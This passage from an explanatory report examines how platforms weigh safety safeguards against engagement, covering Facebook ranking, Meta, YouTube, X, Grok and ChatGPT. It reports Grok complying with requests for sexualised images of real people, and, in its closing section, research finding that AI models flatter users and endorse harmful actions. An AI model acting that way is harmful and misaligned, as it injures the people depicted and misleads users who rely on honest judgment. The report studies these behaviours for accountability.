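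Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 likes and 4 significant comments from friends. It earns 100 + 4 × 30 = 220 points. A post about immigration with 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 25 significant comments earns 20 + 30 × 5 + 25 × 30 = 920 points. If all of those interactions came from strangers, the post would still earn 276, more than the photo. The formula gave an insult as many points as a condolence of the same length, and people who disagree tend to write at length. Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

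Some evidence suggests that this made posts and comments on Facebook angrier. In November 2018 an internal analysis found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. A political party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. The first finding is a correlation and the second is a party's account of its own conduct, so neither isolates the effect of the weights.

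A later change to the weights is better evidence. Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in September 2020. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* traces the first cut to a January 2020 memo. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users afterwards saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity did not fall. Because this safeguard turned out not to reduce activity, launching it is only weak evidence about w, but Facebook still took more than two years to adopt it.

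Facebook disputes much of the criticism of MSI. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because earlier versions of the feed had also counted likes, comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people find ways to exploit any such formula, and that the company had an "integrity" team to limit the damage. A spokesman said that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

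### The limit on removing predicted reshares

In April 2019 a data scientist at Facebook proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach a viewer who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, giving it less influence on civic posts (those about politics and social issues) and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020.

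In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president in charge of integrity, gives a slightly earlier start, writing that the company began gradually removing such scoring for political and social posts in late 2019. He added that the change was still in force in October 2021. Keeping a safeguard for that long would be good evidence of a positive w if it had reduced engagement by a known amount, but the amount is not public.

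Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. Taken literally, this means w is near zero for anything beyond a small loss of MSI. But this is one manager's summary of a meeting, and she gives no number for "material".

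One reason staff wanted a rule that covered every post was that Facebook's software failed to recognise much of the political content in many countries at risk of violence, so a safeguard restricted to political posts missed it. A leaked plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed a month-long test on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. One percent would be a control group and the rest would try three measures: slowing posts that spread quickly through chains of reshares, demoting posts that had passed through two or more reshares, and removing the predicted-reshare score from all content. The team intended these measures for crises and planned to judge them on misinformation and inflammatory content, but also on meaningful social interactions (MSI) and visits.

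A plan like this is worth requesting because staff wrote down which business measures would count before they saw the results. An auditor can then check whether managers applied those measures or found new ones afterwards.

By August 2021, Facebook had changed course and was expanding tests of a similar change to political posts. Backstrom explained the shift by saying that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The tests were part of a wider reduction in political content, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed in 2025.

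### A demotion that reduced visits

The clearest conflict between a safeguard and a business measure arose in 2020. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be judged bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would judge bad and used it to move those posts lower in the feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that objectionable content became less visible but users opened Facebook less often.

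The team wrote in an internal summary that the results were good except for the fall in visits, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable content in the feed than the first version had, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook launched the second version.

Facebook put the business measure first, at least in choosing between the two versions. The launch of the weaker version is not evidence of a positive w, because that version did not reduce visits. A public announcement would probably have mentioned only the weaker version, and readers could not have known that a stronger one existed. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who spoke to the reporters had no authority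 over such decisions. That may be true, but one measure can still decide the outcome when a company considers several.

The managers may also have misjudged their own interests. At a workshop for *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) asked experts from 15 online platforms how well short tests predict long-run effects. The experts agreed that a short test usually gets the direction of the effect right. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. But changes to content quality were one of the exceptions, where a short test could get the direction wrong.

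Facebook itself had examples of early results that later reversed. When it limited notifications to the relevant ones, time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the comparison group. The experiment that gave some users fewer quality safeguards had a similar reversal, from an early gain of about 0.4% more posts viewed to a loss after two years. The early gain dates from 2019, so the loss probably came too late to influence the decision on "bad for the world". If managers believed that the stronger version would permanently reduce visits, rejecting it is evidence about w even if they were wrong.

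### Rejections for political reasons

Some proposals failed for reasons other than engagement. Roose and colleagues describe a tool called "correct the record", which would have told users when they had interacted with a false story and sent them to a fact-check. According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed it because most of the notices would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. A system to demote "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules, was limited to groups for a similar reason.

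Rosen disputed both accounts. He said that "correct the record" had worked less well than the company hoped, and that applying the other system to pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments or let opponents bury a page by filling it with abuse.

Other documents support the staff's account of such decisions. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin cite an August 2019 post in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, in which an employee explained that Facebook had decided not to reduce low-quality news because of "perceived anti-conservative bias". The company told them that it had not withheld any change to the feed because of the change's effect on one party. Tom Cunningham, who later led the workshop paper on content ranking, posted further examples as he left Facebook in December 2020. The leaked file of his notes, Facebook's *Political Influences on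 Content Policy*, includes changes to group recommendations that the company vetoed in July 2020 because they might upset political actors.

If managers fear politicians because they expect regulation or lost business, that is still a commercial reason and belongs in B. An auditor who looks only at visits will misread these cases, because a safeguard that barely reduces visits can still hurt the business in other ways.

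### When engagement falls and revenue rises

Visits and comments are also an imperfect measure of revenue. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher switched ranking almost completely off for 0.05% of users, in a test that Kantrowitz (2021) uncovered in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*. Engagement dropped significantly and people hid 50% more posts, but advertising revenue from the feed went up. According to the passages in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm*, the researcher guessed that people saw more advertisements because they scrolled further to find something interesting. The researcher's other guess was that duller posts gave people fewer reasons to leave the feed for profiles and pages.

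Facebook kept ranking the feed. An auditor who judged the business by advertising revenue would conclude that the company had given up money to provide a better feed, while one who judged it by engagement would conclude that the company had protected its business. The second reading is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues cite what appears to be the same test, in which time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling. In a three-month experiment in 2020, an almost chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by 20%. Managers who expected losses of that size would have treated the extra revenue as temporary.

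An auditor should therefore ask for data on revenue as well as engagement, over the longest period available, and find out which measure managers used. If a safeguard reduces comments but leaves revenue unchanged, launching it is weaker evidence of a positive w than the fall in comments suggests.

### The emergency measures of 2020

Before the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook prepared what staff called "break glass" measures for extraordinary circumstances. Rosen cites limiting the reach of live videos that might be about the election and automatically removing posts at a lower level of certainty than usual. Several days after the vote, Zuckerberg also agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score of each publisher's journalistic quality. Large publishers such as CNN and NPR became more visible, while very partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy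 Democrats became less visible.

Some employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. In December, Facebook confirmed that it no longer gave news quality extra weight, the Deccan Herald reported. Osborne called the extra weight "a temporary change". Twitter, which had made reposting harder and seen sharing fall by 20%, also went back to its old design, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation*.

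Rosen later said that Facebook turned off some measures gradually, as warning signs such as reports of harmful content returned to earlier levels, and kept many of them until the new president took office in January. Investigators for the congressional committee on the Capitol attack were more critical. Their draft findings, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), credit the emergency measures with protecting the election and mention that some company leaders hoped to keep them. But the draft also concludes that after the vote, Facebook and Twitter relaxed important policies that might have limited incitement before 6 January. Hendrix (2023) notes in *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report* that the committee left this 122-page draft out of its final report.

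The withdrawal is equally consistent with Facebook wanting its engagement back and with it ending an emergency programme once the emergency seemed to be over. Some employees believed the motive was growth. To decide between these explanations, an auditor would need the tests that measured how much each safeguard reduced engagement and how much harm it was still preventing in December. Roose and colleagues reported that even the news-quality change's effect on time spent was unclear when staff asked to keep it. If managers never measured that effect, their decision cannot show how much harm they would accept for more visits.

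### How temporary safeguards can mislead a study

The emergency measures also complicated outside research. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta's cooperation, published in *Science* in 2023. They gave a randomly chosen group of Facebook users a chronological feed and compared it with the ordinary ranked feed. The ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm was protecting users from misinformation.

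Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the study had not reported 63 emergency changes Facebook introduced to the ranked feed during the experiment. Using separate data on news links, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period beginning on 3 November, election day. The comparison group was therefore not using Facebook's normal feed for much of the experiment.

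If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would have contained roughly 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological one. That is a reduction of about 22%, compared with the published 41%. If the measures applied only from 3 November, or 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the reduction would be about 32%.

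These figures are only illustrative because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated violations as untrustworthy, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news sites. A surge in election rumours could also have distorted the estimated fall, and the timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still secret. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

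Temporary changes can mislead any study that treats a company's current product as its normal one. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could even improve its feed while researchers were watching and restore the old one afterwards. An auditor should ask for a dated list of every ranking change during the study, including temporary ones, and repeat the measurement after those end.

### Calculating an exchange rate

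With enough decisions, an auditor can estimate how many visits a company will give up to prevent a given amount of harm. One of Cunningham's leaked notes supposes, for the sake of argument, that a team's goal is

engagement − β × prevalence

where prevalence measures how much harmful content users see. The weight β is an exchange rate. A team with this goal should launch a safeguard whenever β times the fall in prevalence is greater than the engagement lost.

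The table shows eight decisions at an invented social network. The trade-off for each safeguard is the number of visits lost for every 1,000 harmful views it prevents.

| Safeguard | Visits lost per day | Harmful views prevented per day | Price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rewarding angry reactions | 0 | 400,000 | 0 | Launched |
| Demote clickbait | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 | Launched |
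| Tell users they shared a false story | 1,500 | 500,000 | 3 | Rejected |
| Weakly demote posts users call harmful | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 | Launched |
| Slow down reshares of political posts | 12,000 | 1,500,000 | 8 | Launched |
| Strongly demote posts users call harmful | 30,000 | 2,000,000 | 15 | Rejected |
| Slow down reshares of all posts | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 25 | Rejected |
| Boost reliable publishers after an election | 60,000 | 1,500,000 | 40 | Launched for six weeks |

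The decisions imply that the company would give up 8 visits to prevent 1,000 harmful views, but not 25. The upper limit is 25 rather than 15, the strong demotion's overall figure, because the managers who rejected the strong demotion had the weak one as an alternative. They were therefore deciding whether to lose another 25,000 visits to prevent another million harmful views. By the same reasoning, extending the limit on reshares from political posts to all posts would have meant losing 38,000 more visits to prevent 500,000 more harmful views, or 76 visits per 1,000 views.

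Two decisions do not fit this range. The company refused to notify users about false stories, even at a price of only 3. If the minutes record that the policy team feared a political backlash, the company was weighing more than lost visits, and the auditor should leave this case out of the calculation and report it separately. The election measure had a price of 40, far above what the company normally accepted. Managers may have cared more about misinformation during an election, or feared that a scandal would hurt them more than losing the visits. In either case, accepting a price of 40 temporarily does not show that they would accept it all year.

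If each visit earns 5 cents, 8 to 25 visits per 1,000 harmful views are worth $0.40 to $1.25. Finding w requires subtracting any money that reducing harm brings in. If advertisers pay $0.30 more for every 1,000 harmful views prevented, w is between $0.10 and $0.95. Without the two permanent rejections, an auditor would have had only a lower limit on w.

Short tests can understate the losses used in this calculation. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds up at a steadily declining rate, a two-week test captures less than a third of it, and the long-run losses could be more than three times as large as the table shows. The auditor should still estimate w from the losses managers expected, and use the long-run losses to predict whether the company will keep the safeguard once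 it learns how large they are.

Counting harmful views can also be misleading, because a thousand views of clickbait do less damage than a thousand views of a call to violence. An auditor with enough decisions should calculate a separate rate for each kind of harm. A safeguard can also be ineffective after it launches. Facebook's demotions could cut a post's score in half, but Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

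A safeguard can also weaken after launch without anyone deciding to remove it. Cunningham described how this could happen at Facebook. Suppose the ranking formula gave less weight to predicted reshares, but teams still got full credit in experiments for the engagement those reshares produced. The new formula might suppress a kind of clickbait that people shared a lot. An engineer who found another signal that also favoured this clickbait would see engagement rise in a test, and could launch the change as an improvement. To catch this, an auditor has to compare the formula with the teams' goals, and measure the harm again some months after the safeguard launches.

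## Comparing conduct before and after incentives change: Meta, YouTube and X

Most auditors will never see a company's launch memos, but they can watch what the company does in public when a safeguard stops serving its commercial goals. Such a change can be a natural experiment, meaning that nobody arranged it for research but it lets outsiders compare the company's conduct under two sets of incentives.

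The auditor first dates the incentive change, which seldom falls on the day the company altered the safeguard. If a government changes in January, a company relaxes a rule in March and harm rises in May, that order fits a safeguard that depended on incentives. If harm began to rise the previous November, either something else caused it or the company acted early because it expected the new government. Managers follow elections, so the auditor should decide beforehand how early a company's reaction can come and still count as a response to the incentive change.

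The auditor also has to choose the measure before looking at the data, because a platform produces hundreds of figures and a few will jump in any month by chance. The number of posts a company removes is a poor measure because it falls both when there is less harmful content on the platform and when the company stops looking for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a video platform relaxes its rule against false health claims on 1 July, after a new government threatens to sue it. A second platform faces no such threat and keeps its rule. The table shows how many of every 10,000 views on each platform went to false health claims. On both platforms the figure rose by 2 a month until June.

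| Platform | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed its rule in July | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Kept its rule | 20 | 30 | 48 |

The first platform's figure rose by 30 from June to December, but it was already rising by 2 a month before the event. An interrupted time series extends that earlier trend past the event and compares it with the actual figures. On that trend, the figure would have reached 62 in December, so the unexplained increase is 80 − 62 = 18.

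Some of that could come from an outbreak of flu, which would increase false health claims everywhere. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group. The second platform's figure rose by 18 after June, so the estimated effect of relaxing the rule is 30 − 18 = 12.

The result depends on whether an auditor compares absolute or percentage changes. Both figures grew by 60% between June and December, so a comparison of percentages would show no effect. But between January and June both figures rose by 10, which was 25% on one platform and 50% on the other. Because the earlier increases were equal in absolute terms and not in percentage terms, the estimate based on absolute changes, 12, is better.

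The comparison group must also be unaffected by the event. If people who post false health claims leave the second platform for the first, the rule change lowers the second platform's figure, and the subtraction exaggerates the effect. One check is to repeat the calculation with an invented date, such as 1 March. If that also produces a large effect, the July result is weak evidence about the rule change.

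### Meta's cut in political content

In February 2021 Facebook announced it would test showing people less political content. Zuckerberg said this was because users did not want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. The company extended the tests that August and had applied the change worldwide by July 2022.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that Meta had also tested a harsher measure, muting all recommendations of political content. Views of publishers that Meta rated as high-quality fell more than views of less trusted outlets, complaints about misinformation rose, and users disliked the result. Zuckerberg abandoned the plan in mid-2022, and Meta kept milder measures. The retreat is weak evidence about w, the amount a company would give up to prevent harm, because the harsher version seemed to reduce both users' satisfaction and the quality of their information.

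The best outside evidence on the milder measures comes from Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, along with 7.9 billion reactions to them. For comparison, they used 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. They first used software to detect breaks in the series, without giving it the dates of Facebook's changes. They then estimated the average reactions to a typical post between breaks.

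That average fell from 2,397 around the 2020 election to 520 between June 2023 and April 2024, a drop of 78%. Two of the steps down were statistically significant, one in spring 2022, when Meta was extending the policy to more users, and one in mid-2023, after it had tightened the policy again. News organisations posted about as often as before. Reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78% over the same years.

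Reactions to low-quality outlets fell the most. These outlets had drawn the most reactions before the change, especially around elections, but all three quality groups converged on a similar low level during the years of suppression. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending the policy. Average reactions to news rose from 633 to 1,193 after the last break in the series, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained.

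The size of the fall depends on the baseline. The 78% fall is measured from an election peak, and reactions had also dropped by 40% after the 2016 election, without any comparable policy. The fall is about two-thirds when measured from the average of 1,551 in the two years before April 2020.

The policy may also have caused part of the 78% rise for shops and sports leagues, because other posts fill the feed when Facebook shows less news. Assuming that news would otherwise have risen by 78% too makes its fall 88% (0.22 ÷ 1.78 = 0.12), which is probably an overstatement.

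Matching breaks to announcements is weaker evidence than it looks. Talaga and colleagues list 399 policy announcements over the nine years, or about one every eight days, so almost any break will have one nearby. They date the last break to 9 December 2024, four weeks before Meta announced its reversal, although the plausible range runs to 12 January. The data stop five weeks after Meta's announcement, at the start of a turbulent presidency, and the team say they can't tell how much of the rebound was due to the news.

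Even with those doubts, a fall this large in news but not elsewhere is hard to explain without the ranking changes. The policy reduced the reach of low-quality outlets, but it also reduced the reach of reliable reporting, so it may not have been a good safeguard. The safety improvement it did bring began to disappear within weeks of a change in political incentives.

### Fact-checking and its replacement

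On the same day, Meta also announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to check facts in the United States and would instead use Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* lists other changes, including looser rules on criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people, and automated systems that would look for only the most serious violations. Meta would review lesser ones when users reported them.

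Meta said it had strayed from its values and should return to its roots in free expression. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) described the decision as the company repositioning itself for the new presidency.

By September 2026, Meta had reported 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 published notes, and 200 million people in the United States who had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is just 0.036 notes per contributor, partly because a note appears only if people who usually disagree both support it. All three of Meta's figures measure activity, not how much false content goes uncorrected.

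A better measure starts from a list of false posts compiled by someone else. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This is a single website, and a proper comparison would also need the share of such posts labelled in 2024. If the website had been a partner in the old programme, that share would have been far higher than 3%, because partners' findings led directly to labels.

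Community Notes reach some posts by politicians, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking. In November 2026 the United States held its first nationwide vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found notes on politicians' posts, though some did not check a fact.

Meta kept its fact-checkers outside the United States, but their future is now in doubt. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its content decisions, urged it to keep both notes and fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta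 not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Because Meta is introducing notes in stages, auditors have a chance they missed in 2025 to choose a measure and record it in these countries, and in others where the fact-checkers remain, before Meta decides.

### YouTube's recommendations and its rules on removal

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting miracle cures. The videos stayed on the site. That December YouTube reported a 70% average drop in the time Americans spent watching recommended videos of these kinds from channels they did not subscribe to.

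For *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid independently used software to track YouTube's recommendations from over a thousand popular news and information channels for more than a year. They used a classifier to estimate how many led to conspiracy videos. The number fell by about 70% by May 2019, then gradually rose, ending about 40% below its starting level. An audit that stopped in May would have overstated the lasting effect. YouTube objected that the software was not signed in and so did not receive the personalised recommendations that most users see.

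*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) combined the two methods from the worked example. The study examined how often people shared YouTube links on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement, with mainstream news videos as the comparison. The result depended on which videos were counted. Sharing of conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending declined on both sites, while sharing of mainstream news grew. But sharing of all videos from conspiracy-oriented channels did not change significantly on Twitter and increased on Reddit.

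YouTube introduced the safeguard when advertisers, journalists and legislators were pressing it to act. The pressure later reversed when Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023 and demanded documents on how technology companies had moderated speech. That June, YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. It said the removals could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence.

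YouTube dropped its separate rules on COVID-19 misinformation in December 2024. The New York Times reported that around the same time, YouTube told moderators to leave up more videos in the public interest, allowing up to half of a video to break the rules instead of a quarter. In September 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that YouTube would offer a chance to rejoin the platform to people whose channels it had closed under election and COVID-19 rules that were no longer in effect.

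These decisions concern which videos YouTube removes and did not by themselves end the limits on recommendations. A video that is available but rarely recommended may do little harm. To find out whether the 2019 safety improvement has lasted, an auditor would have to repeat the measurement by Faddoul and colleagues across 2023 and 2024 with the same channels and classifier.

### Twitter under a new owner

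Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, on 27 October 2022, citing its potential as a global home for free speech. On 4 November he dismissed half the staff, including 15% of the moderation team, and two more rounds of layoffs followed that month, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023).

On 23 November Musk claimed that impressions of hate speech, the number of times people saw it, had fallen below their level before the sale. An early study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), found that hate speech had increased. It followed a sample of users who had posted hateful tweets and compared their daily rates of hateful tweets in the month before and the month after the purchase. Both claims could be true, because people can post more hateful messages while a ranking system shows each one to fewer readers.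 An auditor would need both figures, and Musk's came from data that outsiders could not check.

A month is also too short to tell a lasting change from a burst of provocation by people testing the new owner. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) therefore extended the series to cover the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase, and it stayed up until at least May 2023.

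However, the rise began just before the sale, so the layoffs that followed can't have caused it. Users may have been anticipating the layoffs, though, since Musk had agreed to buy the company in April. Hickey and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any particular policy.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025) compares X's ranked feed with a chronological one, rather than X's conduct before and after a change in incentives. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed about 800 users posts from both feeds. Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose for them.

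Because each user saw both kinds of feed at the same time, the audit is good evidence of what ranking by engagement does. It can't show what the sale in October 2022 changed, because nobody ran the same audit beforehand. It can serve as a baseline for the next change of owner or ranking system.

### Grok and the sexualised images of January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on X. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress her. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

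In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin trace the episode to a campaign for growth. Former employees told them that Musk had championed a new measure called "user active seconds", that xAI had relaxed its precautions on sexual material, and that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. Any kind of publicity might have caused the increase, but it means that a restriction threatened growth at a time when Grok was gaining users.

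The restrictions came in steps, and each one followed pressure from governments.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure up to that point | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | French ministers had gone to prosecutors, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had contacted X | Only paying subscribers could get image replies from Grok's account on X, though other routes stayed open to everyone |
| 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened an investigation, and California announced one that day | X stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and blocked the generation of such images where they are illegal |
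| 21 January | The Philippines had blocked Grok | xAI promised to remove certain tools, and the Philippines lifted its block |
| 23 January | Malaysia's block was still in force | X had added further safety measures, and Malaysia restored access |

Advertisers played no visible part in this sequence. The order of events is weak evidence, because so much happened in two weeks that any restriction would have come soon after some event. Where the restrictions applied is better evidence. DW quotes X's safety team as saying that the limit on Grok's account applied to all users, paying or not. But the block on generating images depended on local law, and after the announcement Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. The harm to a woman is the same in Ohio as in Manchester, so if preventing it had been the main reason, X would have applied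 the block everywhere.

Musk said that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of each country or state, that he knew of no naked images of minors, and that the company fixed faults when users tricked the system. By his account, this safeguard is only as strong as local law. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, describes US allies cracking down while the US government largely stood aside.

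The restrictions also let some sexualised images of real people through. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had produced an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share falls to 2.94% if we exclude the 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

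These figures cover only public replies and omit images that had already been deleted. No figure from early January uses the same method, so nobody can calculate how much the restrictions achieved. The figures do show that a ban X had announced for every user was still failing regularly five weeks later.

Regulators have continued to get results when they name a specific fault. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that accounts that had not passed X's age checks could access some pornography meant to be behind them, and that X corrected this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October it narrowed the investigation to illegal content, and it has made no finding yet. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom acknowledged that month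 that X was responding faster to reports of hate and terrorist material, but remained concerned about how well X removes it.

The European Commission's investigation of Grok was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under EU law assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect the same week. Auditors could repeat the count by Fontana and colleagues before and after the ban, since it is another incentive change with a known date.

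### Profit, political pressure or conviction

Many of these reversals followed an election or a change of owner, and some people see them as improvements. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) supports moves towards freer expression whatever the political motive, and welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused many mistakes. On this view, the companies gave in to politicians or changed their minds, rather than abandoning safety when it was no longer profitable.

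Political pressure counts towards B, the commercial balance, when it threatens to cost a company money. Donald Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison before the 2024 election. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta had changed its rules because of his threats, he answered, "Probably." Meta paid $25 million that month to settle his lawsuit over his suspended accounts, and YouTube paid $24.5 million in September.

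A sincere change of view instead lowers H, the harm that managers think the safeguard prevents. Managers who come to believe that fact-checkers mostly label legitimate opinions will put H near zero, or below zero if they count wrongful labels as a harm. They may then drop the safeguard even while it earns money.

X after its sale to Musk is the most likely case of a company putting principle ahead of advertising income. Musk cut moderation even as advertisers were leaving and advertising prices were falling. He also had large debts to pay and saved money by dismissing staff, so principle was not his only motive. But a company guided only by advertising income would probably have reassured its advertisers.

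Meta is harder to judge. Zuckerberg defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019, and in August 2024 he wrote to Congress that he regretted yielding to the Biden administration's pressure over pandemic posts. Both statements came before the election, so they are better evidence of his convictions than anything he said afterwards. But he kept the fact-checkers for more than five years after the Georgetown speech. If his view stayed much the same throughout, the change in incentives, rather than his view, can explain why Meta ended the programme in January 2025.

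Another test is how broadly a company applies its principles. A company acting on principle should protect speech that annoys the government in power, and should do so even in countries where this hurts the company. EFF hoped Meta would apply its looser rules uniformly, "not just to hot-button U.S. political topics", and an auditor could check this by submitting matched posts from opposing sides and recording which ones stay up. Meta's extension of Community Notes to Latin America is some evidence against a purely American political motive, although volunteer notes are also cheaper than paid fact-checkers.

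The clearest test requires waiting for the incentives to change again. If a later US government favours stricter moderation and Meta brings back its fact-checkers, pressure explains both dropping them and restoring them. If Meta refuses even though refusing harms its interests, its change of view was real. Auditors can write down both predictions now, along with the measure they will use to test them.

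## Following one safeguard through changing incentives: flattery in ChatGPT

Between April 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI repeatedly had to decide how agreeable ChatGPT should be while its incentives changed. An auditor can therefore follow one safeguard, the company's effort to limit flattery, and ask at each decision what a company interested only in profit would have done, which depends first on whether flattery is profitable.

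### How much users reward flattery

The most direct evidence that flattery is good for business comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, on 11,587 questions and statements about things people had done or were considering, and counted how often the replies endorsed the action.

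The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that is almost certainly a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, it covers two sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%. On posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the human rate was zero and the models' rate was 51%, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On statements describing harmful conduct, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

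Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. When participants only imagined being in a conflict, flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 21–28%. Flattery raised trust ratings by 6–9%.

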